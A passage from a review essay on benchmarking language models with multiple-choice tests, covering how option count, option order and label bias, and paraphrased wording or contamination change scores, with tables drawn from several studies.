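| A.X 4.0 | 96.9 | 95.1 | 85.3 | 56.2 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.5 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 20.4 |
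| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 99.8 | 71.2 | 74.9 | 13.1 |

Lee and Son interpret the drops in score as a sign that four-option scores overstate competence, which is a stronger conclusion than the data require. They define a "Bubble Index" as the share of the corrected four-option score that disappears with 100 options, and it reaches 0.82 for EXAONE.

Suppose that for any one correct sentence there is a 1% chance that a model finds it more suspicious than the real error. The model succeeds only if this happens with none of the K − 1 correct sentences, so its accuracy is 0.99 to the power K − 1, or 97% with 4 options, 91% with 10 and 37% with 100. Correcting for chance changes these scores only slightly, to 96%, 90% and 36%, even though the model's ability to detect errors is the same in all three tests. The four-option score is higher because the task is easier, not because the score is inflated. The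 usual correction can't convert one score into another because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether competition from more distractors fully explains the lower scores. Ninety-nine distractors make 33 sets of three, so if the extra sentences only add competition, a model with accuracy p on four options should score at least about p³³ on a hundred. (Differences in difficulty between targets only raise the expected score.) In the full condition, every model scored above this floor. For instance, HyperCLOVA's uncorrected 92.6% with four options gives a floor of 8%, and it scored 21%. But in the easy condition, EXAONE's 99.8% gives a floor of about 94%, and it scored 71%, so something about the long list itself must have lowered its accuracy.

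In the easy condition with 100 options, EXAONE's accuracy dropped by about 6 points for every ten places the error moved down the list. In the full condition, HyperCLOVA chose one of the first ten sentences on roughly 63% of trials and EXAONE on 41%, although the error was among them on only about 10%. The two Gemini models spread their choices almost evenly across the list, even when they were wrong. This suggests that the 100-option scores of HyperCLOVA and EXAONE partly measure a tendency to answer from the top of the list when the choice is hard.

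Adding options also lengthens the prompt, which could itself lower scores. In the easy condition, a prompt with four options had about 260 tokens, and one with 100 had about 2,400. Lee and Son therefore padded the prompts with irrelevant text, before or after the question, until even the four-option prompts were about as long as the unpadded ones with 100 options. The general pattern of results held. With 100 options, no padding lowered either Gemini model's score by more than about 1 point. HyperCLOVA was less robust. In the easy condition, English prose in the worse of the two positions lowered its score by 48 points, whereas a meaningless list in Korean lowered it by 2, so the content of the padding did more harm than its length. The control is useful, but it tests the length of the prompt and not of the option list, since a model can skip a paragraph about astronomy but has to compare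 all 100 options.

The 1,000 trials per target also make the results look more certain than they are. For EXAONE in the full condition with 100 options, the interval based on repeated trials runs from 12.7% to 13.6%. Lee and Son also give an interval based on the differences between targets, which runs from 3.6% to 22.7%. The narrow interval describes how the score would vary with new distractors around the same 30 errors. The wide one describes how well EXAONE spots Korean spelling errors in general, and another thousand trials per target would not narrow it, because the experiment has 30,000 answers but only 30 targets. For A.X, the wide interval is 38.5% to 73.8%. With 30 targets, an interval that wide is possible only if most individual scores lie near 0 or 100, so A.X found some errors almost every time and others almost never.

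In the full condition, HyperCLOVA led A.X by 5 points with four options and trailed it by 36 with a hundred. The deficit is reliable, since the intervals are wide but still don't overlap. The 5-point lead was measured on 30 targets and might disappear with another 30, so the experiment doesn't establish that the two models truly swapped places. It does show that models with similar scores on four options can have very different scores on a hundred.

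### Studies that found little effect

Two studies could be cited against these falls as evidence that option count hardly matters. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. They cut four-option questions to three and two options and concluded that the number did not seem to influence performance. But a model could lose 20 points of accuracy without any change in calibration error if its confidence fell as well.

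Calibration error also changed with the number of options. Going from two options to four raised it from 0.28 to 0.49 on ARC and lowered it from 0.43 to 0.32 on a set of Chinese exam questions. Li and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5-turbo in this experiment, on about 300 questions per dataset, and sorted the answers into 100 confidence bins, an average of about three per bin. They also always put the correct answer last, so it moved from B to D as the options increased, and their own earlier experiments had shown that this model favours some positions over others. These results are not evidence that accuracy stays the same when options are added.

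The result has nevertheless travelled as a finding about accuracy. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…*, cite it that way and ask whether a bigger change, from 5 options to 11, would make a difference. They used 300 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 300 problems of simple deduction from a dataset called bAbI. The last option was always "Something else". In one condition that option was never the key, which gives the cleanest comparison. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the fall that the guessing model predicts from the five-option score:

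| Task and model | K = 5 | K = 11 | Fall | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-4o | 91.3 | 91.7 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Arithmetic, GPT-3.5 | 83.7 | 71.7 | 12.0 | 2.2 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3 8B | 77.3 | 74.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Arithmetic, Gemma 7B | 67.3 | 45.7 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| Deduction, GPT-4o | 80.0 | 77.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Deduction, GPT-3.5 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| Deduction, Llama 3 8B | 69.7 | 63.7 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
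| Deduction, Gemma 7B | 49.7 | 23.7 | 26.0 | 6.9 |

A fifth model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored below chance on both tasks, so the guessing model has nothing to offer there.

On arithmetic, Song and colleagues found no significant difference for GPT-4o or the Llama models, but they used only 300 questions. If a model's answer changes between right and wrong on an eighth of those questions, the 95% interval for the difference is about 4 points either way. The study could easily have missed a fall of 3 points, which is what Llama 3 8B showed and what guessing alone predicts. On deduction, all five models showed significant differences in at least some conditions, so the study does not show that option count has little effect. The effect is about as small as the guessing model implies for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, and several times larger for Gemma.

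Song and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 solved arithmetic problems about equally well with 5 or 11 options but chose the wrong option more often with 11. People checked the model's written reasoning as well as its final choice. The reasoning was right on 80.7% of the problems with 5 options and 79.0% with 11, but the final choice was right 12 percentage points less often with 11. The longer list had three wrong answers within 5% of the true value, while the shorter list had only one close wrong answer. The shorter list, or no options at all, would therefore be a better way to measure arithmetic.

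When "Something else" was the correct answer to every arithmetic problem, GPT-3.5's accuracy with five options was 16.7%, although its reasoning was right on 80.0% of the problems. Weaker models tended to choose the number nearest to their own result instead of rejecting all the listed numbers. GPT-4o, by contrast, scored 97.7%. Changing the wording to "None of the above" raised GPT-3.5's score to 32.3%.

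This can also hide an effect of option count. In another condition, Song and colleagues spread the keys evenly over all positions, including the last. "Something else" was then the key for a fifth of the 5-option problems but only an eleventh of the 11-option problems. The 11-option test therefore contained fewer of the problems that GPT-3.5 found hardest, and the model's score fell by just 3.3 points, from 69.7% to 66.3%. Weighting its scores from the other two conditions by those proportions gives 70.3% and 66.2%, very close to the actual scores. The fall was small because the change in the mix of questions cancelled most of the 12-point effect.

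### When more options are worth having

Extra options add very little precision when the model is strong. For a model that knows 92% of the answers, as Astra appeared to on the 981 Turkish questions, going from five options to ten lowers the standard error of the estimated share known from 0.97 percentage points to 0.91. Even a few questions with a second right answer would outweigh that gain, and Bayram's ten-option test probably has hundreds of them.

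Adding options works better when someone can verify that the new ones are wrong. This is possible in spelling and in arithmetic, where a program can generate any number of incorrect values. An expert usually has to read each option for questions about history or law, and especially for negative questions. A benchmark maker who can find only four sound distractors should use only those and let the option count vary between questions, as MMLU-Pro does. Irrelevant wrong options, such as the unrelated answers that Eltahir and colleagues used to fill their lists of 20, have little effect either way.

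A very long list of options can be justified if the test is meant to measure the ability to search among many similar candidates. A proofreader needs to find one bad sentence in a hundred, so Lee and Son's test with 100 options is more realistic in this respect than the one with four. But it then tests search and comparison as well as spelling, and the position of the key needs to vary so that testers can see which models become less accurate when the key is late in the list. A lower score alone does not show that a longer list makes a better test, because ambiguous options can make a question harder as easily as good distractors can. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, extended MMLU-Pro questions to 15 and 20 options and found that activity in the models' last layer became concentrated in fewer dimensions. They take this as a sign of difficulty,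 which could come from either source.

Bayram has specified, but not yet run, an experiment that would separate these causes. A model would answer the same questions in four forms: the original five options in their original order, the same five with the borrowed ones added as F to J, all ten interleaved but with the original five still in sequence, and all ten in random order. Comparing the first two forms would isolate the effect of the added options, and the other two would show the further effects of relabelling and reordering. With several models, and with experts judging each option independently, the experiment would show how much of a fall like Astra's reflects missing knowledge.

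Scores from tests with different option counts are not yet comparable, even after correction for chance. On the same 981 questions, one model's corrected score was 92.1% with five options and 81.2% with ten.

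## Experiments that reorder the options

A model that can correctly describe a desert should pick "arid and parched" wherever it appears in the list. Reordering the options tests this directly, because the question, the correct answer and the number of options stay the same. Many models change their answers when the order changes. The effect on a score depends on how often the answers change and whether the changed answers favour particular labels. Early studies mostly looked at only one of these factors.

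### The first findings

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that reordering the options substantially changed the accuracy of GPT-4 and InstructGPT on CommonsenseQA and a few other tasks. They conjectured that an answer changes when the model is uncertain between its top options and a bias toward certain positions decides which one it picks. Taking a majority vote over several orders raised accuracy.

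Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, ran a broader study with 20 models on MMLU, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. In one experiment, they moved the key of every MMLU question to the same label. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the models:

| Model | Original order | Key always A | Key always B | Key always C | Key always D |
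|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama 30B trailed GPT-3.5 by 14 points in the original order but led it by 3 when every correct answer was moved to A. This is an extreme case, because no benchmark maker puts every correct answer at the same label. The four scores with all correct answers moved to one label average 53.4% for Llama and 67.2% for GPT-3.5, almost exactly their scores in the original order, so the swings largely cancel out in an ordinary test.

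A is always the first option, so a model that prefers A could be favoring the letter or the first position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by changing the labels and measuring RStd, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across questions grouped by whether the correct answer is A, B, C or D. GPT-3.5's RStd on MMLU was 5.5 points with the usual labels. It was 5.1 when the labels were printed in a scrambled order, such as B, D, A, C, and 1.0 when the labels were removed and the model wrote out its chosen option, so most of the imbalance came from the letters.

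Removing the labels also reduced the imbalance in most of the other models. Zheng and colleagues found the same with two, three and five options, so the preference isn't limited to four-option tests. They built the two- and three-option versions from existing questions. However, removing the labels slightly increased Llama 2 70B's imbalance on MMLU and ARC, perhaps because its preferences for letters and for positions had been cancelling each other out.

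Removing the labels was not a practical fix either. For the open models, it meant scoring the option texts, which usually lowered accuracy. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly did not help (RStd was 6.1), and having it reason first helped only a little (RStd was 4.5).

### Prior correction

Zheng and colleagues instead proposed estimating a model's preference for each label and dividing it out. Their method is called PriDe, and the general name for this approach is prior correction. It assumes that the probability of a label is a product of two parts:

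P(label i) ∝ prior(i) × content(i)

Here prior(i) is the model's preference for label i regardless of which option has that label, and content(i) is the probability the model would give the option labelled i if it had no such preference.

Suppose a two-option item offers "arid and parched" and "lush and tropical". With "arid and parched" first, a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. It answers A both times, so it picks "arid and parched" in the first order and "lush and tropical" in the second.

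The prior is calculated from the geometric mean of each label's probabilities over the two orders, which is √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.69 for A and √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28 for B. Each label is paired with each option once, so the options' content affects both means equally and cancels out of their ratio. Rescaling the means to add up to 1 gives a prior of 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. Dividing the original probabilities by the prior and rescaling again gives "arid and parched" a probability of 0.62 in both orders.

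The tester estimates the prior on about 5% of the items and applies the average to the rest, which the model then answers in only one order. The method needs no answer key and little extra computation. But because it applies the same average to all the remaining items, some answers will still change with the order if the model favours A more strongly on some items than on others.

### Separating how often answers change from where they land

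In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (October 2026), Ok, Park and Lee showed how label preferences relate to changes in individual answers. They presented each item's K options in K orders, moving every option along by one place each time, so that each option appeared once beside each label. The flip rate is the share of items for which the model does not choose the same option in all K orders.

One of their items asks which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A in all four orders of the options, so it was right only when heat was at A. In the other three orders, the probabilities were fairly close, with heat still receiving 32% to 44%.

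A common measure of label preference is the standard deviation of the K labels' shares of all answers. Items that don't flip cannot make these shares uneven, because the model chooses the same option in every order and that option appears once beside each label. Each such item therefore adds one answer to every label's count, even if the chosen option is wrong.

Let FL be the flip rate and g(r) the share of the flipping items' answers that fall on label r. The share of all answers on label r is then

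f(r) = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g(r)

Subtracting an even share, 1/K, from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = FL × (g(r) − 1/K)

Each label's deviation from an even share is therefore FL times its deviation among the flipping items alone. The same must hold for the standard deviation:

SD(f) = FL × SD(g)

SD(g) is the positional skew, which measures how unevenly the flipping items' answers fall on the labels. Two invented four-option models show why it helps to separate the factors:

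| | Flip rate | Flipping items' answers on A/B/C/D (%) | Positional skew | All answers on A/B/C/D (%) | SD of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 0.112 | 31 / 27 / 23 / 19 | 0.045 |
| Model 2 | 10% | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.433 | 32.5 / 22.5 / 22.5 / 22.5 | 0.043 |

Model 1's answers to the flipping items deviate from 25% by 15, 5, −5 and −15 points. The skew is √((0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.15²)/4) = 0.112, and multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.045. The two models are about equally biased by the measure in the last column, but the order of the options affects four times as many items in Model 1.

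The identity is arithmetic and does not explain why a model flips. It is exact for any set of orders in which every option appears equally often beside every label. With four orders drawn at random, its two sides typically differ by about a sixth. Similarly, when each item appears with its key at every label, RStd equals the flip rate times the standard deviation of the flipping items' accuracy across the key's labels.

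Rotating the options misses some flips. Ok and colleagues had eight models answer four-option items with the options in all 24 possible orders. The average flip rate was 47% over all the orders and 38% over the four rotations, so rotations understate how many answers depend on the order. They are still good enough for comparing models, because the results rank almost identically by either rate.

### What the two factors reflect

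Ok and colleagues measured flip rate and positional skew for 41 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They read the models' answers from the label probabilities. Across all pairs of model and benchmark, accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.95 with flip rate but only −0.33 with positional skew.

Some of the stronger correlation is inevitable because every item that flips produces at least one wrong answer among its K answers, so the flip rate can't exceed K times the error rate. For example, a model with 95% accuracy on a four-option test can flip on at most 20% of the items. On two-option tests, this limit alone could account for the correlation. But it has no effect on four-option tests where accuracy is 75% or lower, and the correlation there was still −0.88.

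Flips were most common on items where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. In a random pair of one flipping item and one stable item from the same test, the flipping item had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among items that a model got wrong in every order, so the gap does not only reflect whether the model knew the answer. This fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture about uncertainty but does not prove that uncertainty causes the flips.

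Positional skew had a different source. Answers that changed when the options were reordered leaned towards the labels to which the estimated prior gave more weight, and dividing out that prior reduced the skew. The skew rose when Ok and colleagues assigned the same prior values to the wrong letters before dividing.

### What each repair changes

One alternative to prior correction is to ask each question twice, with the options in a given order and then in reverse. The tester multiplies each option's two probabilities and takes the option with the largest product as the answer. Ok and colleagues compared this method with prior correction on benchmarks with at least three options. They also measured rank reversals as the share of model pairs whose order by accuracy on a benchmark changes between rotations.

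| | No repair | Prior correction | Both orders | Prior correction, then both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items that stop flipping | – | 3.5% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Items that start flipping | – | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Gap in accuracy between the best and worst label for the key | 16.7 points | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Rank reversals | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy | – | +0.5 points | +2.8 | +2.9 |
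| Change in share of stable wrong answers | – | +0.3 points | +6.2 | +6.6 |

Both repairs roughly halve the effect of moving all the correct answers to one label, but in different ways. Prior correction mainly changes which labels the flipping answers go to. It reduced the share that went to the model's most favoured label from 34.9% to 22.8%. The number of flips hardly changed, because almost as many items started flipping as stopped.

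This helps explain why prior correction left the rank reversals at 15.4%. In most benchmarks, the correct answers stay spread over the labels in every rotation, so a preference for A affects a model's total about equally each time. The rotations differ in which uncertain items happen to have their correct answer at a label the model favours. This chance effect touches fewer items when fewer answers flip, and answering in both orders was the only method that reduced flips. Even then, about one pair of models in ten changed places, so how to compare two models remains a separate problem.

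Having a model answer in both orders removes only some label preferences. With four options, reversing the list swaps A with D and B with C. Using both orders therefore cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but leaves a preference for A and D over B and C unchanged. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for both A and D. In the four-option tests, about half of a typical preference remained, which is why correcting for the prior first narrowed the accuracy gap further.

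Combining the answers from both orders also increased the number of stable wrong answers. Of the items that stopped flipping, about two in five settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of those cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other across the different orders, so combining the orders mostly reinforced an existing preference. Accuracy still rose, which makes the method worthwhile, but the gain in right answers was much smaller than the fall in flips.

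### Chat models

The results of Ok and colleagues described so far come from open models, read in a way that gives the same output each time for the same prompt. A commercial chat model may answer differently when asked the same question twice, so an answer can change between two orders without the order having any effect. Ok and colleagues checked this with three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions. They asked for a one-letter reply and compared two answers to the same order with two answers to different orders:

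| Model | Answers that differ, same order | Answers that differ, different orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Of the three models, only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer detectably more often when the options were reordered than when the same prompt was repeated. Its flip rate over four orders was 34%, which would look like severe order sensitivity without the repeated-prompt comparison. A conservative statistical test found no positional skew in any of the models.

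Order sensitivity and accuracy can also change separately when a tester alters how a chat model answers. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, a study from August 2026, tested four models on 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 from ARC Challenge, rotating the options each time. When the models answered directly, the MMLU results were:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) | RStd (points) |
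|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 5.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions when the options were reordered. It would still pass a test for label preference, because its accuracy hardly depended on the position of the correct answer.

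Asking Llama to reason before answering raised its accuracy by 6.5 points. It also removed most of the model's label preference, lowering RStd from 5.6 to 0.8, but barely reduced its instability, as the flip rate stayed at about 53%. By the identity, dividing RStd by the flip rate gives the unevenness among flipping items, which fell from about 0.10 to 0.015. Some of the remaining flips may occur because the reasoning differs each time, which would be the same kind of variation that Ok and colleagues found by repeating prompts.

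Hanna and Feng also tried a two-stage method with GPT-4.1 mini. The model first answered in its own words without seeing the options, and a language model then matched that answer to one of the options. The flip rate on MMLU fell by 7.6 points and RStd by 1.6, but accuracy didn't change significantly. When they matched answers by text similarity instead of using a language model, the order of the options could no longer affect the result, but accuracy fell sharply because the model's own wording was often hard to match to an option.

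These findings are compatible with the correlation of −0.95 because the two studies compare different things. Ok and colleagues compared many models, and weaker models are unsure more often. Hanna and Feng's four models follow the same pattern when they answer directly, most clearly on ARC, where the flip rate rises from 6% to 30% as accuracy falls from 96% to 77%. The relationship between flip rate and accuracy doesn't hold when only the answering method changes within the same model. A lower flip rate after a change of method is therefore poor evidence that the new scores are more accurate.

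### Replacing the letters with dashes

Zheng and colleagues had found that scoring open models without labels usually lowered their accuracy. In *ABCD*, published in February 2026, Nowak, Cadet and Chin proposed a way to avoid this. They put the same dash in front of every option and had the model write out the full text of its answer. A small embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers, then picked the option closest to that answer. This method lets the model reason before answering and adds only about 3% to the computing time.

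Nowak and colleagues tested 13 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks, moving the correct answer to each position in turn. On average, the variance of a model's accuracy across these orders was 0.33 times as large as with letters, and accuracy fell only slightly. This threefold reduction in variance narrows the typical spread of scores, measured by the standard deviation, by only about 43%.

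The set-up also makes letters look worse than they would in an ordinary test. The prompts contained five solved examples, and Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answers in these examples along with those in the test questions on every benchmark except GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the correct answer to every example is C, a model can get the next question right by repeating C.

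A control experiment in the same study showed how strong this effect can be. It used 1,000 questions made from random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary answer key, so an unbiased test should give a score of 25%. When the options were labelled with letters, some models scored above 95%. When the options were marked with dashes and the models answered with the full text, several scored close to 25%, though others stayed near 50%.

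GPQA gives a fairer comparison because its examples did not change. On GPQA, the new method reduced the variance in 9 of 13 models, and the average ratio was 0.49. That is still a useful improvement, but each variance comes from only five scores, so the results for individual models are unreliable.

On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, the average ratio was 0.99, meaning no gain. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to a strong reliance on position. Replacing the letters with dashes still leaves the options in some order, so a model can favour those at the top of a long list.

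### Decision models and long lists

Decision models' answers can depend heavily on the order of the options, even when the options aren't labelled with letters. A decision model takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text. Companies use these models to route documents or to choose an AI agent's next tool. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight open models, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and two commercial services, OpenAI's Decisions API and TypeSafe AI's Jev.

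They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads every option between identical markers. On MMLU-Pro, its answer changed between two different orders of the options 32% of the time. So although letters caused most of the imbalance that Zheng and colleagues measured, removing the letters does not make individual answers stable.

Liu and colleagues tested each item in as many orders as it had options, with each option taking each position once. Their main measure is worst-case accuracy, the share of items that a model gets right in every order. Circular evaluation of image models uses the same rule. On MMLU-Pro, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy by this measure.

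To study the effect of option count, Liu and colleagues used 200 requests to a voice assistant from a dataset called CLINC150. The model had to pick the user's intent from a list. They kept the requests fixed and added wrong intents until the list had all 151. The table shows how many points worst-case accuracy fell below average accuracy:

| Model | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 151 |
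|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Decisions API | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 19.1 | 38.2 | 47.8 |
| Jev | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| d3-nano, 2.2 billion parameters | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Mammoth, 27 billion parameters | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The OpenAI service's loss grew from 2.2% of its average accuracy with 4 options to 55.8% with 151. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the longer list, because the number of orders grew along with the number of options. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right in each order, independently of the others. It would be right in all of 4 orders 96% of the time, but in all of 151 orders only 22% of the time, even though it was no more sensitive to order.

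Mammoth's small loss shows that 151 orders do not necessarily cause a large drop, so the OpenAI service's result reveals a real weakness. But an application usually sends each request once, in one order. The service's average accuracy with 151 options was still 85.6%, and two different orders gave different answers 13.5% of the time. Those figures describe the risk for a single request much better than the 55.8% does.

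Larger models were more robust on the voice-assistant requests, but size helped much less on hard knowledge questions. On MMLU-Pro, Mammoth's accuracy fell from 77.3% on average to 66.9% in the worst case. The drop for d3-nano, which has less than a tenth as many parameters, was only about 3 points larger. The two models differ in their training, so even this small advantage may not come from size.

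These losses do not apply directly to chat models. A decision model cannot reason before it answers, and Liu and colleagues cite work in which long reasoning reduced position preferences, though not in every case. A decision model's output also hardly varies when the input stays the same, so nearly all of its flips come from changes in option order. The closest equivalent to a decision model is a language model tested by reading its label probabilities after a single pass.

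Liu and colleagues then compared eight remedies on their own model, which averaged 67.9% over seven datasets and lost 10.4 points in the worst case. Prior correction increased the loss to 12.5 points. Some of the increase came from poor estimates, since preferences for up to 151 positions were estimated from only ten requests (5% of 200). But correction did not help on the larger multiple-choice sets either, which agrees with Ok and colleagues' finding that a single correction for the whole test leaves most flips in place. Averaging the probabilities over eight random orders cut the loss to 3.5 points but required eight times the computation.

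The most effective remedy, tree attention, changes how the model reads the options. The model processes each option with access to the question but not to the other options, and every option starts at the same position number, so the model has no information about their order. Only the final step, which compares the options, uses all of them. A model trained this way had the same average accuracy as the original, 67.9%, and even the worst ordering of the options did not lower it. Processing each option without the question also removed the order effect, but average accuracy fell to 60.5%. The drop was largest on questions containing a negation, from 68.0% for the original model to 44.4%.

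Tree attention requires access to the model's internal workings, which testers of commercial chat models don't have. Testers can apply it to an open model without retraining, but doing so lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

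## Experiments that change the language or wording of the questions

Someone who knows what a desert is like can pick "arid and parched" whether the stem reads "A desert environment is" or "Which of these describes a desert?" Researchers have changed the wording, language and source of benchmark questions to test whether the same is true of models. They often call any of these changes a distribution shift, but the term covers at least four kinds of change, and a lower score means something different for each.

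| Change | Example | What should stay constant if the test measures knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The desert stem, reworded in English | Whether the model gets each item right |
| Translation | The desert item in Swahili | The key, and whether a model that reads both languages well gets the item right |
| Native questions | An item from a Swedish entrance exam | Roughly the order of the models, if they read Swedish equally well and the two tests cover similar knowledge |
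| New subject or source | A law question instead of one about deserts | The order of the models, but only if those that know more about one subject also know more about the other |

Only a paraphrase allows a strict test, because it changes nothing that matters to the answer. After translation into Swahili, a model that knows about deserts may score lower because it reads Swahili badly. That score is useful to anyone who wants to use the model in Swahili, but it is weak evidence of what the model knows.

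### Rewording in the same language

Making one option longer can change a score more than replacing the model. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write longer versions of the options in MMLU and ARC Challenge, instructing it not to hint at the answer. They then lengthened only the correct option or only one distractor. The table shows MMLU accuracy in per cent. All the models date from 2024, and none reasoned before answering.

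| Model | Original | Longer key | One longer distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | 93.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.5 | 87.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

The rankings changed too. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B were 0.2 points apart on the original items, but Qwen led by 4.4 points with longer keys and trailed by 7.7 with longer distractors. The smallest Qwen model scored 16 points below GPT-4o mini on the original items but above it with longer keys.

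A preference for long options is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-4o had the answers when it wrote the longer versions, so it may have made some keys easier to recognise, although a manual check of 100 rewritten examples found a problem in only one. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 70.0% with keys of up to 10 words to 84.0% with keys of more than 20. Accuracy did not fall steadily as a distractor got longer, although it should have if models simply preferred longer options. Models also tended to choose the key when all the distractors were longer, which suggests that they may favour whichever option stands out.

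Zhao and colleagues also replaced each multiple-choice item with two true-or-false statements, one containing the correct answer and the other an incorrect option. A model had to judge both correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time, the same as on a four-option question. GPT-4o's score on MMLU fell from 84.7% to 59.5%, and its rank among seven models fell from first to third. This test changes the format as much as the wording, because the model can no longer compare the options.

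Their third experiment replaced irrelevant nouns, such as the names of people and animals, in the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. All seven models lost between 3.0 and 10.4 points, but their order stayed the same. The losses were larger when the new words were further in meaning from the old ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.0% with close replacements and to 70.7% with distant ones. A language model made the replacements, and any problem it accidentally broke would add to the loss. GSM8K also has no answer options, so the experiment can't show how noun changes affect which option a model chooses.

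### Paraphrases as a test for memorised wording

Scores may fall after rewording because of contamination, meaning that test items or close copies of them were in the model's training data. A model that has memorised the sentence "A desert environment is arid and parched" may recognise it without understanding it. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work showing that a model can memorise an item without this changing its answer, and evidence that paraphrased copies of test items raise scores but are missed by searches for matching text. Researchers therefore look for signs of contamination in the scores themselves.

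The obvious sign is a higher score on the original wording than on a paraphrase, but the paraphrase may simply be harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, corrected for this by subtracting the same gap in a clean model:

contamination signal = (original − paraphrase) for the tested model − (original − paraphrase) for a clean model

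The correction matters most on HellaSwag, where models choose the best ending for a passage. Clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because rewording made the items harder. If a model scored 80% on the originals and 57% on the paraphrases, the 23-point gap would look like heavy memorisation, but the correction would reduce it to about 2 points.

Xiao and Cheng checked the method on 74 versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained on known material. The average signal was 18.7 points for models trained on the test items and −1.2 for those trained only on the legitimate training set. They then applied the method to 47 public models on ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU. The models' rankings on the original and paraphrased items correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed more contamination than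 other models on two separate checks.

This is good evidence that memorised wording did not greatly distort the ranking of those models, which all date from 2024 or earlier. Their scores could still be inflated, because contamination that raises every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The correlation also covers 47 models of very different strength, so it does not show which of two closely ranked models is better. A heavily contaminated model can still gain a lot from memorised wording. When Xiao and Cheng added such a model to the GSM8K ranking, it dropped 17 places after they switched to paraphrases.

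Other studies have found larger effects of rewording, but it is less clear that memorisation caused them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions from six subjects so that they referred to things indirectly, and six models lost an average of 7.0 points. The loss reached 19.8 points in law and in ethics, where a text search had also found much contamination. However, indirect references add a step to the question, exact wording is especially important in law, and there were only about 17 questions per subject. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found a drop for two 7-billion-parameter models on ARC but did not determine whether the cause was memorisation or general sensitivity to wording.

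*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives a reason to take that second possibility seriously. It found that paraphrasing a question turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Memorising the original wording can't explain the gains. Reporting only the net fall in accuracy leaves them out, just as averaging accuracy over several option orders leaves out changes in individual answers.

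### The same items in many languages

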